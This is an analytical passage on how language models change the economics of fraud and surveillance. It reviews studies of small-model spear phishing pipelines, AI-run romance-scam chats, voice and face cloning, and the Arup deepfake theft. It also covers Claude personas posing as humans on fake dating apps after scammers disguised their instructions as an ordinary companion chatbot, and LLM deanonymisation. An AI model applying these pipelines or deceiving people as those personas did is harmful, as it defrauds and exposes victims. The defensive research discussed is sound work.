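The same may be happening to much more elaborate cons. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar, a software engineer, describes a fake company that puts a programmer through several job interviews. It steals his email login when he signs a confidentiality agreement, and the thieves read his mail for months until there is serious money to take. Criminals could always have done this by hand, but it was only worth the effort for a valuable target. Goregaokar thinks language models are making it worthwhile against ordinary people.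 Within days of his writing about it, a version of the con hit at least five people who work on the programming language Rust, though it is not clear whether those attackers used AI.

Carlini and colleagues apply the argument to software. Finding a security flaw takes a lot of work however few people use the program, so attackers concentrate on popular programs and mostly ignore obscure ones. To see whether a model could change this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It flagged 54 as vulnerable, of which 19 actually were, including three with severe flaws.

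The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. But the model couldn't produce working attacks, so people had to check all 54 by hand, and a flaw that affects a few hundred users isn't worth much. Carlini and colleagues concluded that this kind of attack was very unlikely to pay at 2025 prices.

Carlini and colleagues reached a similar result for extortion. Ordinary ransomware locks files until the victim pays, which doesn't work on people who have backups. A model could instead search the victim's messages for something he would pay to keep secret. When they tried this on the published emails of 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair. No cheaper model could do it reliably, and reading the whole collection with Sonnet would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot to spend on one possible blackmail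 victim.

Both results depend on model prices, which fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini 16 months after the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price, and it was better at finding passwords in the same emails. A similar price drop would cut the cost of searching the 200 extensions from $270 to under $3, and the main expense would then be paying someone to check the flaws.

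## Personalised phishing with small models

The click rates in those profit calculations come from two different experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about half of the emails that Heiding and colleagues sent to 101 volunteers. Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models to write emails to the staff of a German university, and presented the results at USENIX Security in August 2026. The German experiment is the better test of whether a modest model is good enough, because it was far larger and the recipients hadn't volunteered.

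### From an address to an email

The system starts with only a work email address. It searches the web for the address and passes the first five pages to Llama 3.2 3B, which picks out the text about the address's owner. DeepSeek-R1 14B condenses this text into a short profile. Phi-4 14B then chooses a plausible sender from a list and writes the email, typically a conference invitation, collaboration proposal or seminar notice.

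The team tested models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models larger than 3 billion were only slightly better at picking out the relevant text, and much slower. The smallest models were erratic. When asked only to choose a sender and answer in a fixed format, three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 9%, 65% and 100% of the time, so parameter count is a poor guide to performance at that size.

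Writing the email was harder. The small models often produced badly structured messages, so the team fine-tuned Phi-4 on emails that GPT-4o had written for fictitious people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many clicks a small model would get without fine-tuning, but an attacker needs a larger model's help only once, to create the training data.

Processing all 4,010 people with public information took about 50 hours, or 45 seconds each. The graphics card cost $100 and the searches cost $20, which is three cents per email. The researchers also read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content, a step that a criminal would probably skip.

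### Testing the headline

Of the university's 7,741 employees, 3,731 had no public information the system could use, so each received one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. Of the other 4,010, 3,310 received a personalised email from the small models, 600 received a generic email, and 100 received an email from a senior security researcher. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

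The small models' emails got clicks from 330 of their 3,310 recipients (10.0%). Among the generic emails, the click rate was 3.7% for GPT-4o's survey and 4.1% for the password reset. The expert's emails had by far the highest rate, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails (24.2%).

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, multiplying it by 2.74. Counting the expert's emails as personalised reproduces that figure exactly, so it isn't a figure for the small models alone. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, gives 2.4 in the text and "three times" in the subtitle.

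A bigger problem with all of these figures is that 86% of the people who got generic emails had no public information about them, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Only 83% of the emails to them arrived, compared with 96% of the small models' emails, and some of the addresses that accepted mail may belong to people who never read it.

The fair comparison is with the 600 people who had public information but got a generic email, because the researchers chose them at random. The paper's appendix gives their results. The table below combines the two generic emails. It counts only delivered mail, so the overall rate for personalised email is 10.4% rather than 10.0%.

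| Public information about the recipient | Clicked on a personalised email | Clicked on a generic email | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 times |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 times |
| Most | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 times |
| All three groups | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 times |
| None | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | |

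Personalisation increased the click rate by a factor of slightly less than two. Because the generic emails drew only 32 clicks, the 95% confidence interval for that factor is wide, from about 1.25 to 2.5, but it still excludes the published figure of 2.74.

Even 1.8 may slightly overstate the small models' gain. The password reset email closely resembled those in the university's earlier phishing exercises, so staff had practice spotting it. Compared with GPT-4o's survey invitation, which was new to them, the gain is only 1.5 times, though that figure is based on 18 clicks.

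A week before the first phishing emails, the university also told all staff about the exercise, linked to training material and asked them to delete suspicious messages. BIFOLD lists this warning, the staff's earlier training and the use of simple models as reasons why the true effect is probably larger. The warning is a sensible reason to expect a higher click rate, but not a larger gain from personalisation, because a warning reduces clicks on generic emails too.

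The university exempted the sending server from its spam filter. This would normally be a serious flaw in such a study, but it seems to matter less here because the commercial filter flagged one out of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran their messages through it. But they note that they reused sender names, and that a filter could have blocked the campaign once somebody noticed the pattern.

### Why the richest profiles did worst

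People with the most public information clicked half as often as the others, although the system knew more about them. The obvious explanation is that prominent people are more careful. But they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else did, which suggests that something was wrong with the personalised emails they got. (Ten clicks per group is not much to go on.)

Czybik and colleagues think that the models made poor use of long profiles. Emails based on short profiles stuck closely to the few known facts, while longer profiles led the model to paraphrase and drift off the subject. In the group with the most information, 70% of the emails shared almost no key terms with the profile, compared with 65% and 62% in the groups with less. This difference fits their explanation, but it looks small given that the click rate halved.

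Wrong details are another candidate. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied facts about their own jobs and then rated emails that GPT-4o wrote from them. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that people said they would open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. More detail helped when it came from the recipients themselves, but they also said that vague or incorrect details made them suspicious. A small model that reads five web pages has many chances to get something wrong, and the German profiles sometimes mixed up people with similar names.

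It is also possible that well-known academics receive so many real conference invitations that they can recognise a fake one, or that they ignore all invitations. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

An attacker doesn't seem to need a model that can process large amounts of information about a target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but did not send them. Most of the useful information came from the first few posts, and each email used only one or two facts about the person, with the model inventing the rest. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis based on a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, found that more people completed the requested action when emails were tailored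 to the organisation than when they were tailored to the individual.

### What a click costs

The expert's 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, that is $403 for 24 clicks, or about $17 per click. The small models' 3,310 emails cost $99 for 330 clicks, or 30 cents per click, which makes the machine 56 times cheaper. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian average, the expert's clicks cost $2.66 each and the machine is nine times cheaper. (A senior security researcher earns more than the average wage, of course, so the real gap is probably wider.)

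To get 330 clicks, the expert would have to write about 1,375 emails, which is four weeks of full-time work.

The machine's advantage, like the profit per email, depends on nobody supervising it. One minute of checking per email, at the American wage, raises the cost per click from 30 cents to about $6.

An attacker could also send everyone the same generic email. Compared with that, personalising 100 emails costs $3 and brings in four or five extra clicks, so each extra click costs roughly 65 cents. That is still cheap, though less dramatic than the comparison with the expert.

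### Why the smaller experiment got five times the clicks

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, 12% of recipients clicked on a generic email, compared with 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from the AI alone and 56% for emails from the AI with a human checker. The figure for the AI alone is based on 14 clicks from 26 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 71%.

The tie between the experts and the AI looks especially fragile. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and oddly, 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13 (38%). The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the tie doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched a human who tailors every email, as the German expert did.

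Several differences between the studies raised the rates. The volunteers signed up through university flyers and mailing lists, for a $5 gift card or donation, and expected "targeted marketing emails", whereas the German staff had just received a warning about phishing. The volunteers had also stated their affiliation and field of work, which made it easy to find the right person online. The AI's research was accurate and sufficient for 88% of them. Many were students, and some of those who clicked said they were looking for a job or applying to research programmes like the one in the email.

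The volunteers clicked on generic emails about twice as often as comparable German staff did, which suggests that the setting accounts for a factor of about two. The automated emails did about five times as well as the German ones, which leaves a factor of about two and a half for the stronger model, the better information and luck. This split is very rough, because the volunteers' 12% click rate on generic emails comes from only three clicks.

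The German rates are more typical of ordinary workplaces. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and 7.2% clicked.

### Does a bigger model get more clicks?

Better models would probably get more clicks, up to a point, but the evidence is thin. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 112 participants, in which emails by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44% and emails that people wrote with psychological techniques got up to 79%. The German expert's 24% also shows that the small models' 10% could be improved on. The researchers treat 24% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, though it isn't obvious why a model couldn't beat an expert who had seven minutes.

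The 2026 studies that compare models don't measure clicks. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested five models, all old by now, and had other AI models judge nearly 18,000 emails. The judges rated 99.7% of GPT-4's emails as persuasive, compared with 96.3% for Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, and 78.5% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Gemma. Both open-weight models were much worse than GPT-4 at inventing a credible sender, at 59% and 57% compared with 88%, and Llama often signed its emails with names like "ComedyLover".

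These scores are weak evidence of how persuasive the emails are to their targets. The judges could only answer yes or no, and nearly every email got a yes, so the scores don't distinguish decent emails from excellent ones. The Utrecht thesis measured clicks and found no significant difference between GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini. That is consistent with the idea that a short email doesn't benefit from the extra ability, but both models come from the same company and neither is as small as the ones in the German study.

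Model ability matters more for building a fake website. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) had 40 models each try five times to copy a real site from a picture. Every reported Llama model and both 30-billion-parameter Qwen models failed all five times, while several commercial models succeeded every time. Some failures had more to do with the coding software than with the task. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored zero, after writing almost nothing.

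This limit on small models gives people little protection, because the attacker needs 3,000 different emails but only one fake login page, which he can build himself, buy or copy.

An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by sending more email. Each email costs three cents, so an attacker with a 10% click rate can afford to get as many clicks as one with a 24% click rate by writing to 2.4 times as many people. Better writing is worth paying for when there are few suitable targets, such as the handful of people in a company who can approve large payments.

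### Defences before and after the click

If each of 50 employees has a 5.9% chance of clicking on a generic email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95%. Personalisation raises that chance to more than 99%. Small models therefore add little for an intruder who needs only one account in a large organisation, but they add more for a thief who earns money from each victim.

Language models might improve phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it caught 97% of them, including all the AI-written ones. But GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, far too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, with phishing at about 1% of all email, a filter would flag about five legitimate emails for every phishing email.

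Staff can also report phishing emails, which lets the security team delete the same message from other inboxes. At Walmart, 16.8% of employees reported the email, more than twice as many as clicked. Personalisation weakens this defence because every recipient gets a different message, so the security team can't use one report to find the rest unless they share a sender or a link. In Francia and colleagues' survey, people who didn't intend to click were also less likely to report the more personalised emails and more likely just to delete them.

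Czybik and colleagues also recommend publishing fewer personal details. Their results only weakly support this, since the people with the least public information clicked most. Trimming a long profile to a short one might even improve the attacker's email. Removing all findable information would prevent this particular attack, but a university can't do that for its staff.

The remaining defence is to limit the harm a click can do. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which at least 7.4% of visitors to phishing sites gave up their login details and then suffered fraudulent transactions. At that rate, the 330 clicks in Germany would have produced about 24 victims. Most people who click come to no harm, and security measures can further reduce the number of victims.

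Czybik and colleagues put these measures first. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Attackers can trick people into passing on a code from a text message, so security keys that check the website's address are safer. Giving each employee access only to what the job requires makes a stolen account less valuable, and dividing up the network makes it harder for an attacker to move from one machine to the next. Opening attachments in an isolated environment helps keep malicious software from spreading.

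Speed matters too, because an intruder can use one account to attack others. Bethany and colleagues describe attackers who took over seven accounts at a large American university, set up inbox rules to hide their messages and tried to divert payments to an overseas account. The cleanup took more than 2,000 hours of work and cost about $73,500.

None of this would stop the man with the fake invoices, because he only needs a bookkeeper to pay him, not a password or a click. The bookkeeper can guard against him by phoning the supplier on a number already on file before changing any bank details. This check works equally well whether a person, a small model or a very large one wrote the email.

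## Romance scams and cloned voices and faces

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds trust over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Keeping up a relationship is harder than getting someone to click a link in an email, so the scam is a tougher test of whether a modest model is enough.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) give the best account of how romance scams work. They interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mostly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

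### Contact, trust and extraction

Workers begin by sending huge numbers of messages, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, to find out who is lonely and has money. One survivor had to learn each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who seemed poor or doubtful (the same screening that Herley described for email scams).

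To build trust, a worker then chats with the victim every day for weeks or months, pretending to be someone attractive and successful, and gradually brings up investing. This doesn't take much talent. One survivor described copying and pasting from scripts. Another posed as a woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it.

Senior staff take over when it is time to extract the money. They get the victim to put money into a fake trading platform, show him invented profits and often let him withdraw a little to convince him that the platform works. Then they press for larger deposits. When he tries to take his money out, they invent fees. One survivor had heard that a copy of the platform cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

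In one division of about 300 people at a scam compound in Myanmar, 87% of the staff used scripted text chat to contact victims and build their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, or did management and technical work. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

### What the workers use ChatGPT for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it mainly to translate messages, polish drafts into a particular style (such as "upper-class professional"), and draft replies from a pasted chat history.

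A model doesn't need to be very good to do these jobs. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists the ordinary translation services Google Translate and DeepL alongside ChatGPT among the scam compounds' tools. The worker also sees each reply before pasting it into the chat, so he can fix or discard a bad one.

Translation greatly increases the number of people a worker can reach. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that in one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. He could hardly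 have written to most of them in their own languages without help.

Fuller automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described experiments such as having a model write the opening messages or answer several victims at once. None reported a model building a victim's trust entirely by itself.

### A week of chatting with a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could gain people's trust as a romance scammer does. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were people, but one was a program in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages and GPT-4o summarised earlier chats. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the model and about four (18%) for the person. The volunteers also trusted the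 model more (p = 0.007).

The model needed some help to pass for a person. The program around it broke long messages into short bursts, added typos, waited before replying and went offline at night. Even so, the model failed to recall one volunteer's name and once repeated its introduction. The volunteers readily accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today."

The difference in installations is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people received both requests, so its statistical significance depends on how many complied with both. An exact McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers, gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. If even one of them didn't, p is at least 0.07. The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some volunteers may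 have preferred the productivity app.

The result for trust is sturdier, although two of the four scales behind the overall score fell short of significance.

The human partners were university trainees with six hours of preparation. Real scammers have months of practice, so the comparison overstates the model's relative skill. But a worker with 100 chats open can't give much attention to any of them, so a real scammer might do worse than a trainee.

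A bigger problem is that the volunteers knew they were in a study, and their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Installing an app for a researcher is very different from sending your savings to a stranger. The experiment was also much shorter than most romance scams, though Koorimannil said he had only four days to make each victim fall in love.

When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It could also mean that people can spot the signs if they think to look, in which case warning them might help.

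Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old but not small, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small model could do the same. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested a wider range of models. They built a simulated dating site, social network and webmail service, and had AI agents attempt a whole romance scam, ending with an email that asked for a bank transfer. Moderately sized open-source models could complete the scam independently, but very small models couldn't.

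EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that 19 models made ten attempts each. Only 21 attempts reached the point of requesting a bank transfer, all by open-source models. The simulated victims always complied, so the test measured whether an agent could work through the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. A model that fails this test might still be useful to a scam worker who handles the websites himself and only needs the model to write the next message.

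### Trafficked labour and the price of models

Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a commercial model. In December 2026, Francis and colleagues estimated that moderately sized open-source models cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

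Both could be right, because model prices fell in between. If a model cost ten times as much as a trafficked worker in early 2025, and its price then fell a hundredfold in 16 months, as prices did from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, it would have cost a tenth as much as the worker by mid-2026.

A successful simulated scam cost about 20 cents, but the simulated victim never hesitated. Scamming a real person takes weeks, and most people never pay. The 20 cents also leaves out the failed attempts. At the average of about 30 cents per run, all 190 runs would cost $57, or $2.70 for each success.

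These sums are still tiny compared with victims' losses, which are often tens of thousands of dollars. If a real courtship needed 100 times as much computing as a successful simulation, the computing would cost $20 per person. A syndicate could cover that cost by taking $20,000 from one person in 1,000.

A whole compound would save less than 90%, because it would still have to pay its senior staff. If everyone in the Myanmar division cost the same and the cost of chat fell by 90%, the total cost would fall by 78%. Senior staff presumably cost more than trafficked workers, so the saving would be smaller than that.

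Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate making contact and building trust but to leave extracting money to people. The extraction stage is short, but it requires improvising when a victim resists, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. Insiders considered it too important to hand over to a machine.

If chatting with victims becomes almost free, the number of people who can extract money from them will limit how much a syndicate steals. With ten times as many trusting victims, the same senior staff would have to concentrate on the richest ones, train more colleagues or let a model attempt the extraction.

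It isn't clear what automation would mean for the people held in the compounds. A syndicate could replace them, which would also leave the police with fewer buildings to raid. Or it could keep them and have each one handle more victims, as Koorimannil's bosses did. Gressel and colleagues warn that automation won't immediately end the use of forced labour.

### Copying a voice or a face

Text is enough for most of a romance scam, but some victims want to see or hear the person they have fallen for. Other frauds depend on imitating someone the victim already knows.

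A voice-cloning program learns from recordings of many speakers. It converts a short sample of a new voice into numbers that capture how the person sounds, then uses them to speak any text in that voice. Microsoft's VALL-E, a research system from early 2023, needed only three seconds of audio. Several free voice-cloning models have fewer than a billion parameters and run on a gaming graphics card.

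Face-swapping software replaces the face in each frame of a video with somebody else's, keeping the original expression and head angle. Early versions needed many pictures and a long training run for every new face. Since 2024, free software has been able to swap faces live on a gaming computer, using a single photo.

During a live face swap, the scammer still does all the talking, smiling and nodding. The software changes only how he looks and doesn't have to understand the conversation. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders described using synthetic media, such as a face swap in a brief video call to "prove" that a persona was real.

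A model can also talk to the victim. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) describes simulated phone scams in which agents based on GPT-4o succeeded 36% of the time. A scam that took over a cryptocurrency account succeeded in 40% of attempts and cost about 12 cents. Many attempts failed because the agents misheard the victim, and others because they could not navigate a bank's website.

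### Can people hear the difference?

Listeners usually mistake a good voice clone for the real speaker, and they also struggle to tell whether a voice is artificial at all. In a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners judged this correctly about 60% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

How well people detect cloned voices varies with the cloning system, the language and the listeners. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%. Knowing the speaker doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In one experiment, participants who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Training can improve detection, but a background in computing doesn't seem to.

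*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. On average they did worse than chance, often mistaking each kind of voice for the other. They listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech software increasingly reproduces.

Even 70% accuracy in telling cloned voices from real ones would be of little use in daily life, because most calls are genuine. Suppose ten calls in 1,000 use a cloned voice, and a listener judges 70% of both kinds correctly. He would catch seven clones but wrongly suspect 297 real callers, and would soon stop trusting his judgment or stop answering the phone.

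The tests probably also overstate how well people detect cloned voices, because the listeners know that some of the voices are fake. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter crying on the phone is unlikely to be thinking about audio quality.

### The Arup video call

The $25 million video-call fraud described earlier targeted Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million.

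Everyone on the call except the victim was fake. Police said the criminals had copied the faces and voices from public YouTube videos (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The fake videos were recorded in advance and included no dialogue with the victim.

The AI produced convincing footage but never had to answer a question. That was enough because the criminals had invented a reason for secrecy and set up a meeting in which the employee only had to take instructions.

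The footage seems to have mattered, since the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and paid. But criminals have stolen as much without deepfakes. Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed in 2015 that impostors had tricked its finance department into transferring $46.7 million. Fake video may be most useful against people who have learned not to trust emails.

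### A network of fake dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three in four of the profiles users saw were personas run by Claude, Anthropic's model, while real people handled the live video. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for the conversations with in-app coins.

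Sending that many messages by hand would take about 117 people working 12 hours a day for the two weeks, each sending one message every 30 seconds.

The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and deflected requests for photos or video calls. The studio paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. When these workers chatted, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio's staff designed the apps, hid the payment system from app-store reviewers and got access to Claude through resellers.

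Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model ran the personas, but the scams in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the company's most capable ones. It also doesn't say how much the users spent.

A model did even less in another dating scam, in which OpenAI found that scammers had used ChatGPT to write promotional text and ads for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. People then pressured the men into making large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

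Francis and colleagues found that the safeguards of frontier models held up against romance scams in a simulation where one agent had to do everything, including asking for the money. On the dating apps, Claude received what looked like instructions for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the payments happened elsewhere. That may be why it stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users said they were seriously ill.

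Content filters also have difficulty detecting romance scams. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that stopped before anyone asked for money, and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations. All three filters flagged some romance conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a friendly joke as harassment.

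## Surveillance that tolerates errors

A police force could store every post and travel record in a city long before it had a practical way to read them all. Officers had to go through the records themselves, so they did this only for people they already suspected.

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling personal traits in 520 Reddit profiles by hand, or 13 minutes per profile, though the average profile had only 11 comments. At that pace, labelling a million such profiles would take 108 full-time staff a year. Staab and colleagues estimate that language models did the work 240 times faster, at a hundredth of the cost.

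### From records to a list of names

Suppose a government wants to find the organisers of a protest, and holds posts, photos and phone records for a million residents.

A model can first summarise each person's records, leaving out small talk and keeping what is distinctive. If it accepts images, it can also describe a banner or a street sign in a photo. An officer then reads one paragraph instead of a thousand posts.

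The model can also infer traits that the person never stated. In one example from Staab and colleagues, someone complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

The model scores each summary against a description of the people the government wants to find, and flags those that score above a cut-off the government chooses. A lower cut-off catches more organisers but also more bystanders.

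Some posts will come from anonymous accounts. To link those accounts to named people, software converts each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings is fast, so the software can pick the 100 closest named profiles out of many thousands. A language model then reads those 100 and chooses one as the match, or none.

This is a batch of short jobs, like the 3,000 invoice emails, so a mistake about one resident doesn't affect the work on the next.

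### One million people, 100 targets

Suppose 100 of the million residents organised the protest. The model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The government gets 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

Where courts require evidence against each person, the police can't arrest 10,089 people just for being on this list. At most, they can use it to decide whom to investigate. A repressive government can detain everyone on it, catching 90 of the organisers. The other 9,999 people suffer most of the harm from the errors. The wrongful detentions may even help the government, because people whose harmless neighbours have disappeared are likely to stay away from the next protest.

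The model wrongly flags 111 people for every organiser it correctly flags. Detaining everyone flagged makes sense only to someone who thinks catching one organiser is worth detaining 111 other people. A scammer who approaches the wrong person wastes his own time, whereas these mistakes mainly harm the people wrongly flagged. A user who cares less about those people can therefore accept a less accurate model.

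Mistakes still take up the government's time, since officers have to find and question everyone on the list. The table assumes that this takes one working day per person and that an officer works 250 days a year.

| False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Officers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 40 |
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 200 |

A government with plenty of officers can therefore make do with a poor model, though a better one would save it a lot of work.

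Checking the flags with a second model of the same accuracy would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. That assumption is optimistic, because both models would read the same misleading posts.

### Guessing traits from text

Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer eight traits, such as age, income and location, from Reddit profiles. GPT-4 got 85.5% right. Llama 2, an open-weight model, got 66% right with 70 billion parameters and 51% with 7 billion.

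The researchers scored models against their own reading of the posts, counting only the answers they were fairly sure of. The scores therefore measure how well a model matches a careful human reader on traits that the posts reveal, and many people's posts reveal less than these.

All of those models are now very old. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested newer ones on synthetic comments published by Staab's team. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open-weight models, got 58% and 57% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. A 3-billion-parameter Llama got 54%, but a 1-billion-parameter one got only 33%. Random guessing would have scored about 13%.

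A model that runs on a home computer does this job about three-quarters as well as GPT-4o. Performance drops sharply below 3 billion parameters, much as it did in Czybik and colleagues' phishing system.

Small models fall further behind when several guesses have to be right at once. If the guesses are independent, a model that is right 57% of the time gets three traits right for 19% of people, while one that is right 71% of the time gets all three right for 36%.

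Yan and colleagues tested two defences. When GPT-4o rewrote the comments, its accuracy at guessing traits from them fell from 71% to 27%. They also found strings of text that people could add to their posts to make a particular open-weight model refuse to guess, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to zero. But a government that noticed the strings could delete them, and neither method protects posts it has already copied.

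### Putting a name to an account

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest, so the names it gave were right 90% of the time.

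Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which comes to $1.50 to $6 per correct name. A million attempts would cost $1 million to $4 million, a small sum for most governments.

People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so the 67% is probably much too high for people who are. On a career forum, where posts revealed less, the agent found only 9 of 36 people.

A larger experiment shows how tolerating errors affects the number of people who can be identified. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared an older matching algorithm, embeddings alone, and embeddings followed by language models, with GPT-5.2 making the final check. The table shows the share of people each method found, depending on how many of its matches had to be right.

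| Method | 90% of matches right | 99% of matches right |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26% | 4% |
| With GPT-5.2, little reasoning | 55% | 36% |
| With GPT-5.2, much reasoning | 54% | 45% |

When 99% of matches had to be correct, the best method found ten times as many people as embeddings alone. When 90% had to be correct, it found only twice as many, and the extra reasoning made no difference. Someone who can tolerate one wrong match in ten therefore gets much more out of embeddings alone, and gains less from a stronger model.

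Every person in that experiment had an account to find. In practice most people wouldn't, which brings back the problem of the 9,999 wrong flags. Lermen and colleagues addressed this with Reddit accounts that they had split in two. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches and still be right 90% of the time.

Their data can't support that claim. To be right that often, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts that had no true match. They tested about 5,000 such accounts, and even no wrong matches among them would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, only about 1.5% of the system's matches would be right.

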